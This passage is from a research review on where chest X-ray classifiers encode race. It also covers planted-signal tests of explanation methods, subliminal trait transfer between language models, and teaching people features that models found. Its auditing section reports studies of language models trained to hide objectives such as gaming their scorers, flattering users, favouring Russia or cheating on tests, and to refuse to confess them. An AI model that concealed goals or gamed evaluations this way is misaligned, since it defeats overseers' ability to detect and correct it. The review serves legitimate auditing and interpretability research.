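Changing the encoder barely affected the false positives. The median difference within hospitals was 0.092 for the public encoders, 0.096 for encoders trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, and 0.093 for one with random weights. A classifier can therefore treat racial groups differently even if its encoder has learned nothing about race.

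This doesn't show that the classifiers ignored race, because even random weights preserve some information about it. The pattern could come from a classifier that slightly lowered the score of every patient it identified as Hispanic, or from real differences in age, illness or the circumstances of the scan. After Lotfinia and colleagues accounted for hospital, beam direction and age, the differences between groups remained significant in 88 of the 117 classifiers, but the researchers did not have data on every illness. They suggest that hospitals check the threshold for each group before retraining a network, though they did not test whether separate thresholds would solve the problem.

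### Erasure and privacy

Askari and Golnari asked whether encoding demographics also makes it easier to tell which patients were in the training data. An attacker who can tell that a patient's X-ray was used in training may learn that the person was treated at a certain hospital. To measure this risk, the researchers trained 200 small classifiers on frozen activations, each using a random half of the patients. They then compared each patient's scores from classifiers trained on that patient with scores from the other classifiers.

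How strongly a network encoded a patient's race, sex or age did not predict the risk that an attacker could recognise that patient's data as training data. In CheXpert, all 72 correlations were between $-0.035$ and 0.035. The type of classifier mattered far more. With RAD-DINO, the attacker's AUC was 0.694 when the classifier was linear and 0.907 when it was a small neural network, although the two diagnosed about equally well. Cutting the neural network's training from 30 passes over the data to 5 also lowered the attacker's AUC to 0.694. Erasing demographics with LEACE did not reduce the risk.

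The erasure did change some diagnoses. Classifiers built on BiomedCLIP called ill patients under 40 healthy more often than ill patients in the largest age group, and the difference fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points after erasure. With RAD-DINO it fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The results for race were inconclusive. The difference between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the uncertainty range for that drop included zero, and with RAD-DINO the difference fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points.

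This is better evidence than a correlation that the model uses demographic information, because Askari and Golnari changed the activations and the errors changed too. The choice of measure matters, since erasure lowered overall AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 even though the errors changed. But they erased age, race and sex together and retrained the classifiers, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of race.

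### A direction or a circuit

These studies locate race only as directions in the activations along which patients of different races have different average values, such as the difference that residualization subtracts. None identifies a circuit, meaning the channels in successive layers that detect something in the X-ray, combine it with other information and pass the result to the output.

A direction for each racial category is easy to find in a network trained to predict race, because the weights of the last layer already provide one. But in a DenseNet or a ResNet, each final activation is an average over the whole image, so a direction in those activations cannot show whether the cue came from the collarbones, the soft tissue or the exposure.

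To identify a circuit, researchers would have to trace the direction back through the earlier layers to the channels that supply it. They would then need to disable those channels in the original network, without retraining, and show that it fails to predict race but keeps its other abilities. Methods such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a larger set of simpler features, might provide better candidates than whole directions. But the remaining nonlinear signal suggests that race information is spread over more than one direction, so disabling a single pathway may have little effect.

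## Experiments with a signal planted in advance

When a study proposes a location for the race signal, nobody can check it against the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training data, or a behaviour in a model, and testing whether a search method finds it. Missing the planted signal is a failure, and reporting a cue in a model that never learned it is a false alarm.

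### Cues added to X-rays and photographs

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations can reveal a cue that the user doesn't already suspect. The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis in knee X-rays and name dog breeds in photographs. In some training sets they added a cue to the images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

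A network may ignore a planted cue, so the team measured how much each network relied on it. If $T$ adds the cue to an image $x$ and $j$ is the class that carried the cue in training, the score is

$$P\big(f(T(x)) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

The score is the chance that adding the cue switches the network's answer to class $j$. The team counted a network as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues.

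They then compared heat maps with an ideal map that marks only the cue, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. These are the results for images that contain the hospital tag.

| Heat map | Hand X-rays: network uses tag | Hand X-rays: network ignores tag | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
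| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they often highlighted it almost as strongly when the network ignored it. A person looking at the maps for the dog photographs could hardly have told the two networks apart. The maps may just have highlighted the tag's sharp edges.

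Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at images without one. To imitate this, the team compared the two networks' maps on clean images and concluded that the maps would not reveal the cue. The figures are less clear, because the maps did differ on hand X-rays, where the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. But two normal networks may also produce different maps, and a user would need a normal network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the cue is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

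The blurred background was the hardest of the three cues to detect. Heat maps detected it poorly. TCAV, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user has defined in advance, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it detected the blur poorly even when they tested for it. Blur is the cue most like the race signal, because it has no outline and covers a large area.

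The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people not warned about possible cues, those who saw only the flawed model's predictions gave it a median of 4, and those who also saw an explanation gave it 3. The explanations made people hesitate but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only for people who were both warned and shown TCAV explanations.

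### Artificial brain scans

Heat maps did better in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (Stanley, Souza and colleagues, 2023). The researchers made 2,002 artificial brain scans by deforming a single template in ways that real brains vary. A deformation in one region, the left insular cortex, stood for a disease. A second deformation stood for membership of an invented group, and they put it in 70 percent of the diseased brains and 30 percent of the healthy ones. In one version the second deformation was next to the disease region, and in another it was on the opposite side of the brain.

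The researchers also made the same brains without the group deformation and trained the same network, from the same starting weights, on every version, so differences between the versions must come from the planted deformation. The table shows how much the deformation widened the gap between the groups, in percentage points. Detection is the share of diseased brains that the network identified.

| Training | Near: detection | Near: false alarms | Far: detection | Far: false alarms |
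|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.1 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| Reweighing | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Unlearning | 12.2 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

Reweighing gives some images more weight in training so that the group no longer predicts the disease. It removed the gap almost completely. Unlearning trains the network until a second classifier can no longer identify the group from its activations. That classifier's accuracy fell to chance, but much of the gap remained when the two deformations were close together. A newly trained classifier might still have identified the group. Even so, the network appeared to have lost the attribute and still treated the groups differently, in a case where the cause was known. This strengthens doubts about claims that race has been erased from a diagnostic network.

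SmoothGrad maps, averaged over ten correctly classified brains, highlighted both the disease region and the planted one. The task was easier in several ways than finding the race signal. The deformation was compact, and because every brain came from one template, the maps lined up when averaged. The researchers also knew which region to measure and had a network trained without the deformation for comparison. Stanley and colleagues don't expect the results to apply directly to models trained on real data.

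*Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* placed artificial lesions on real brain scans and found that heat maps marked the lesions better when the network classified the scans more accurately. The lesions were again compact, so this finding may not extend to the race networks, despite their high accuracy. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026) produces more realistic 3D brain images in which the researcher sets the causal relationships.

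### Training on patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) planted patterns that, unlike a hospital tag, people cannot see even when they know where to look. They started from adversarial examples, which are images with faint changes that flip a network's answer. They proposed that these changes alter patterns that predict the label in ordinary images, whereas earlier researchers had tended to treat adversarial examples as flaws in the networks.

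They define a feature as any number $f(x)$ that can be computed from an image. With two classes, labelled $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it stays useful after the worst possible small change $\delta$:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

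The patterns in question are useful but not robust. To test whether a network can learn from them alone, the team took a photograph $x$, say of a dog, and chose another class $t$, say "cat". They then searched the images within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ for the one that a trained network $C$ most confidently called a cat:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} L_C(x', t)$$

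Here $L_C$ is the network's loss. The new image still looks like a dog, but the team labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, so every label looked wrong to a person. In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

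| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The fixed rule is the stricter test because a network that learned from the visible dogs would call ordinary dogs cats and nearly always be wrong. An accuracy of 43.7 percent must therefore come from the invisible patterns.

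Critics narrowed the claim without overturning it. Gabriel Goh showed that in the random version, a little visible information leaks into the new labels, which explains a small part of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, visible information can only mislead the network. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing useful about ordinary images, so some adversarial examples don't rely on predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights.

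Ilyas and colleagues could list the change to every pixel, but nobody could say what the pattern was. They conclude that as long as networks rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. It is unknown whether race networks rely on them. The original race network's sensitivity to noise and blur is consistent with such reliance but doesn't establish it.

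### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pick up a trait from text that has no apparent connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated the original design:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love some animal, then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
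2. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. The researchers put 50 questions about its preferences to the student, 100 times each.

A person reading the training data would see only numbers. In one experiment, training on this data raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent. There was no effect for dolphins.

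The result depends heavily on how the student learns. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that freezes the model's weights $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The figure for wolves was 1.0 percent at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22.0 percent at rank 256, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The student that reached 50.4 percent fell to 12.9 percent when the researchers left out the system prompt it had seen in training.

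Researchers have had some success in finding the signal in the numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number occurred. Between 40 and 92 percent of the effect survived in small Pythia models, and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Much of the signal in the Pythia models is therefore in how often each number occurs, which no single list would reveal. This resembles the brightness counts that partly predict race from X-rays. Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect in larger models, so order probably matters more there.

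Nief and colleagues took the search inside the student further than any of the race studies by switching the learned correction on and off at individual words. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when the correction was active only at the word "Qwen", the model's name in its system prompt, and little remained when it was active at every word except that one.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the trait to a single direction. They averaged the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love the animal, and took the difference:

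$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

Removing this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers almost entirely prevented students from acquiring the trait. The student learned a similar direction, and resetting its activations along it to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait. The student was not retrained during this test, so it could not compensate.

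Both teams knew which trait to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) comes closer to a real search. It identifies the trait without using the training data, by comparing the student's LoRA correction with directions that represent words in the original model. This method requires a word for the trait, so it would not help with the race signal.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student sharing a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required. Blank and colleagues found that directions from one model were much less useful for predicting another model's numbers. But Tang and colleagues found some transfer, though weaker, between models that started from different weights. In the table, a run counts as a success if the student favoured the target animal more than every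 control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, so they overstate the typical effect. A shared starting point makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all of a model's weights, which Nief and colleagues had not.

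Researchers who plant a trait can miss part of what a student model learns if they test only for that trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a related trait more strongly than the one the teacher had.

### Audits for planted secrets

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered it.

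In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used a smaller language model as the auditor. They trained models to keep one of three secrets: a word that the model hints at but never says, a coded instruction that it follows, or the user's gender. They tested black-box methods, which use only the model's input and output, and white-box methods, which also use its activations. One white-box method, the logit lens, translates activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict.

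The best method was prefilling, a black-box technique in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. Prefilling methods exposed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. When the auditor asked directly for the secret word, almost nothing worked, possibly because a model can refuse without representing the word internally. The auditor had a considerable advantage in all these tests because it knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it had only two answers to choose from.

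AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

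| Extra tool | Access to activations | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a chat, with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as which tool the auditor used. The easiest models to audit had learned the behaviour from documents, and the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on them, averaged over all tools. The hardest had learned it from conversations and had stricter training against confessing, and the average fell to 22.2 percent. On the hardest models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools raised the average success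 rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models but lowered it on models with the stricter training.

Finding a relevant feature was often not enough for the auditor to identify what had been planted. In models that criticise AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder showed features for AI governance, and the auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the auditor failed to work out what they meant.

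### How far the results carry over

Planting a signal can make it easier to find. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues found that white-box methods were unrealistically good at finding the secret word, because the models had trained on little besides conversations about the secret, which biased their activations towards it. They had to add at least ten times as many unrelated conversations to prevent this. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly warn that behaviours from narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. LoRA may add to the problem because it limits the number of directions in which training can change the model.

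The planted behaviours in AuditBench can also be described in a sentence, and the most successful tools worked by getting the model to produce revealing text. A network that classifies X-rays outputs only a few probabilities, so nobody can prompt it for text about the features it detects.

The audits are harder than the race problem in one respect, because their models were trained to conceal the answer and an X-ray classifier is not. Success on planted signals is therefore only a rough upper estimate of what a method can do on ordinary ones. Failures are more informative when the planted signal is simple. If a method misses a blurred background that researchers are specifically testing for, there is little reason to trust it to find a cue that nobody has described.

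A planted signal could resemble the race signal much more closely. The cues in the image experiments were each in one region, but the race signal seems to repeat across the chest. Suppose that researchers planted a faint pattern in all nine patches of an X-ray. Each patch alone predicts the label with an AUC of 0.80 ($z^2 = 0.71$), and within each class the scores of any two patches have a correlation of $\rho = 0.32$. By the bell-curve calculation, adjusted for this correlation, $K$ patches together have

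$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{K z^2}{1 + (K-1)\rho}}\right)$$

This gives 0.91 with all nine patches, about what the race networks achieved in the patch experiment, and 0.907 with any one removed. A search that deleted one patch at a time and retrained would find almost nothing, even though the researchers would know that every patch contained the signal.

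## Teaching people what the model has found

Researchers can test a search method on signals they planted themselves, because they already know what it should find. They can test a feature that nobody planted by trying to teach it to people. If the feature is real and people can see it, those who learn it should get better at predicting the label on new cases. The test needs correct labels for those cases, but not a correct explanation of the network.

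*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) cites a precedent from poultry farming. Professionals need long experience to tell male from female day-old chicks. When the psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar explained one distinguishing feature to novices, the novices quickly did about as well as the professionals, so the difficulty had been in finding the feature rather than learning to use it.

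### Sex in photographs of the eye

Researchers have looked hardest for such a feature in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex, which ophthalmologists had never learned to see in these photographs, with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of patients. They also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 for always guessing the average age, and identified smokers with an AUC of 0.71. They predicted major heart and circulatory events over the next five years with an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator.

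In a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the prediction of sex from fundus photographs. Later replications had lower AUCs than the original study, with 0.93 in Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, and 0.80 among ordinary clinic patients in Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*.

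Several teams tried to find where in the eye the cue lies. Poplin and colleagues showed heat maps to three ophthalmologists without telling them what the networks were predicting. The maps for sex marked the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78 percent of images and the blood vessels in 71 percent. In half of the images they also marked areas with no specific feature. The maps came from smaller networks trained separately for this purpose, so they may not show where the network that reached 0.97 found the cue.

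Korot and colleagues' results suggest that their network uses the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The network was right for 85.4 percent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 percent of eyes with disease at the fovea. As with altered X-rays, some of that drop may occur because diseased eyes look different from the images the network was trained on.

In 2021, Ilanchezian and colleagues used a BagNet, a network that scores each small patch of an image separately and then combines the scores. A map of these scores shows exactly what each patch contributed, but the network can't use relations between distant patches. Delavari and colleagues report that most of the evidence for "male" came from the optic disc and most of the evidence for "female" from the macula, the area around the fovea. The BagNet study did not establish which features in those areas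 mattered.

### From heat maps to measurements

Yamashita and colleagues started from anatomy instead. They compared about 40 measurements of the retina in 76 men and 36 women, and a combination of these measurements classified sex correctly in 77.9 percent of people. Calling everyone a man would have been right 68 percent of the time, so the measurements improved accuracy by only about 10 percentage points. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a follow-up in schoolchildren, lists some of the differences: women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities, a more oval optic disc and an upper artery that ran closer to the fovea. Delavari and colleagues add that the team did not correct for testing so many measurements, and that nothing links these measurements to what a network uses.

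Delavari and colleagues trained a network to predict sex, using 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUCs were only 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets, probably because it had about 540 times fewer training images than Poplin and colleagues' networks. The team then used Guided Grad-CAM to make heat maps, and they altered photographs to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

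The team used these impressions to write 14 hypotheses that they could test by measuring the images with software, such as that men's vessels have more branches. Guided Grad-CAM had failed Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks, but the team used it only as a source of ideas, and a hypothesis based on a misleading map would fail its test.

Nine hypotheses passed a test on 100 new photographs. The team retested them on another 400, and five remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The effect size in the table is the difference between the averages for men and women, in standard deviations. The last column gives the AUC calculated from the second effect size, using the same bell-curve formula as for the nine patches.

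| Feature | Effect size, first 100 | Effect size, next 400 | AUC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More branching points in men's vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Darker ring around men's optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| More of the upper outer retina covered by vessels in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

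Every difference shrank on the second set, and the difference in optic disc size fell from 0.71 to 0.12. Choosing the features that look best in a small sample exaggerates their differences, so the retest was essential. The two weakest features that passed it are still doubtful, because their adjusted p-values were 0.045 and 0.048 and the tests treated all 500 photographs as independent, although they came from only about 370 patients.

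These features are real on average but very weak. Even if all five were independent, together they would give an AUC of only 0.65. Four of them describe the same network of vessels, so the true figure is probably lower.

### Training doctors and novices

The team then tried to teach the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, a participant saw one man's retina and one woman's side by side and had to pick the man's. Each participant did 100 trials before the training and 100 after, without learning whether they were right. The training took about 15 minutes and included a short presentation on the features, followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown.

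Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6 percent of the time and the novices 52.0 percent, no better than chance. Afterwards they scored 65.9 and 66.2 percent, so the ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage.

The share of pairs that a person gets right can be compared directly with a network's AUC. The trained participants did about as well as the network that had inspired the features, on the lower of its two results, but fell far below Poplin and colleagues' 0.97. By the bell-curve calculation, reaching 0.97 would take about 20 independent sets of cues, each as informative as what the participants learned.

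The experiment can't show whether people improved because of the features they were taught or because they practised with feedback, since no comparison group practised without seeing the presentation. The participants also scored slightly higher than the measured features should allow. They may have judged the vessels better than the software did, or picked up other cues from the practice pairs. Accuracy during practice was higher still, at 74 percent for doctors and 80 percent for novices, which suggests that the practice pairs were easier or that some of the learning faded quickly.

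A small study of knee X-rays did include a comparison group. In *From AI to Eye*, Faghani, Tiegs-Heiden and colleagues (2024) trained a network that told men's knees from women's with 96 percent accuracy. They then used X-rays labelled by sex to teach six human readers. Three of the readers also saw maps of the regions that affected the network's predictions, made by covering parts of the image. Two weeks later, on 50 new X-rays, the average accuracy of all six had risen from 62 to 77 percent.

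The readers with maps reached 80 percent and those without reached 74 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the group with maps improved significantly on its own starting point. That doesn't show the maps helped, because two groups can fall on either side of a significance threshold by chance. With three readers in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Its results are consistent with the readers having learned mostly from labelled examples. Faghani and colleagues also suggest that knowing the task was possible motivated the readers to learn it.

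### Extracting concepts from a chess program

Both studies taught people to recognise sex, a familiar category, whereas researchers in chess tried to teach ideas that players might have no name for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had probed the program for concepts that people already had.

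AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores sequences of moves. The extraction used both:

1. The researchers collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. Whatever separated the two versions was probably something the program had learned late in training.
2. For each position, the search provided the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and several inferior sequences that it rejected.
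3. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ in the activations along which the preferred sequence scored higher than the rejected ones at every step. They called this direction a concept.
4. They then found other positions in which the same direction separated the preferred sequence from a rejected one. These served as examples of the concept.

Step 3 solves the problem

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \;\text{ for all } t, j$$

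where $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the preferred sequence, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the same for a rejected sequence that branches off at move $j$. The quantity $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. (In practice the inequality needs a margin, because $v = 0$ would otherwise satisfy it.) For a concept that the program tries to avoid, the inequality points the other way.

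Most concepts found this way were useless or familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. A student qualified only if it chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 percent of a concept's examples, which suggested that it did not yet know the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Training the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a control, helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

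The novelty filter compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from human games. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction $v$ from the main patterns of activation in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived both filters. A concept that passes is poorly represented in games people have played, but a grandmaster may still understand it.

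In one example, White moves a bishop to attack a knight and provokes Black into pushing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to a square it could have reached directly. The detour appears to waste a move, but the pushed pawn leaves Black's king exposed, and several moves later White can safely trade the queen for two lesser pieces. The researchers describe the underlying concept as a mix of exploiting weaknesses and improving piece placement, and warn that their description may miss part of it.

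### Four grandmasters

The test used four of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They attempted the puzzles, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

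| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the evidence is weaker than the published statistics imply. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. They also report that scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Since scores change by whole puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for those results. The gain is still probably more than luck, but it could plausibly be as small as 0.2 puzzles per concept.

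The researchers didn't use a control group either, although they had used a control when the student was a program. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions before taking the same final test. Without such a group, the researchers can't rule out that the gain came from learning AlphaZero's general style, for instance that the answer is often a quiet move that looks wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already search for unusual moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

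If the result holds, it is an important case for locating unfamiliar abilities, because the researchers taught concepts they could not name. The extraction provided a set of related examples, and the players used their expertise to learn the concepts from them. This approach requires learners who are already close to the model's level.

### A marker for Alzheimer's disease

In a medical example from 2026, researchers found a feature with a name and a unit of measurement. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes the work in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The company studied Pleiades, a model built by the biotechnology company Prima Mente. Pleiades processes fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, and a classifier that uses the model's activations can detect Alzheimer's disease.

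Researchers expected the classifier to depend mainly on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. Linear probes showed that Pleiades encoded both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and used gradients to estimate how much each of its features influenced the classifier. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

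The team then discarded the large model and measured fragment lengths directly. They calculated seven statistics, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, for each of 354 regions of the genome. They selected 11 of these 2,478 numbers, fitted a simple statistical model to data from 81 people, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

| Measurements used | AUC on new people | 95% confidence interval |
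|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length by itself therefore predicted the disease moderately well in new people. None of the cues named for race in X-rays has yet done the same for race. With only 25 people, the true AUC could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent, and the intervals for length and methylation overlap widely. The simple model did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease (0.51), so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

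Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The full account more cautiously describes it as an early proof of concept. According to that account, fragment length may reflect a confounder, such as how the samples were collected, and larger studies are still under way.

### What is missing for race in X-rays

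The table compares these cases with race in chest X-rays on three conditions that make a proposed feature easier to check. A compact cue is one a person can describe briefly. An independent measurement records the cue without using the network.

| Case | Compact cue | Independent measurement | Objective score | Result on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, retina | Partly: vessels and the ring around the disc | Yes, but each is weak | Patient's record | People rose from 52% to 66% |
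| Sex, knee | None named | None reported | Patient's record | People rose from 62% to 77% |
| Chess | No, only sets of examples | No | AlphaZero's move | People rose from 25% to 47% |
| Alzheimer's | Yes: fragment length | Yes | Clinical diagnosis | Simple model reached an AUC of 0.78 |
| Race, chest X-ray | Candidates only | Possible, but not done | Patient's record | No test |

Guesses about race can be scored objectively, and the public collections contain far more labelled examples than any of these experiments needed. But no one has confirmed a compact cue for race. The Google panel that reviewed generated X-rays proposed three candidates, though it didn't measure them in real patients or teach them to anyone.

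The knee and chess studies suggest that researchers could start teaching people before any cue is confirmed. They could show people pairs of X-rays, one from a Black patient and one from a White patient matched for age, sex and the direction of the beam, ask which is which, and reveal the answer after each guess. One group would get only this feedback, a second would also learn the panel's cues, and a third would get the feedback along with plausible but false cues. If the panel's cues help, the second group should do best on X-rays from a new hospital.

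Such a study could recruit novices instead of radiologists, since novices learned as much as doctors in the retina experiment. Scores after training in that experiment varied between people by about 4 percentage points. With a similar spread, 30 people per group would usually be enough to detect a 3-point difference between groups.

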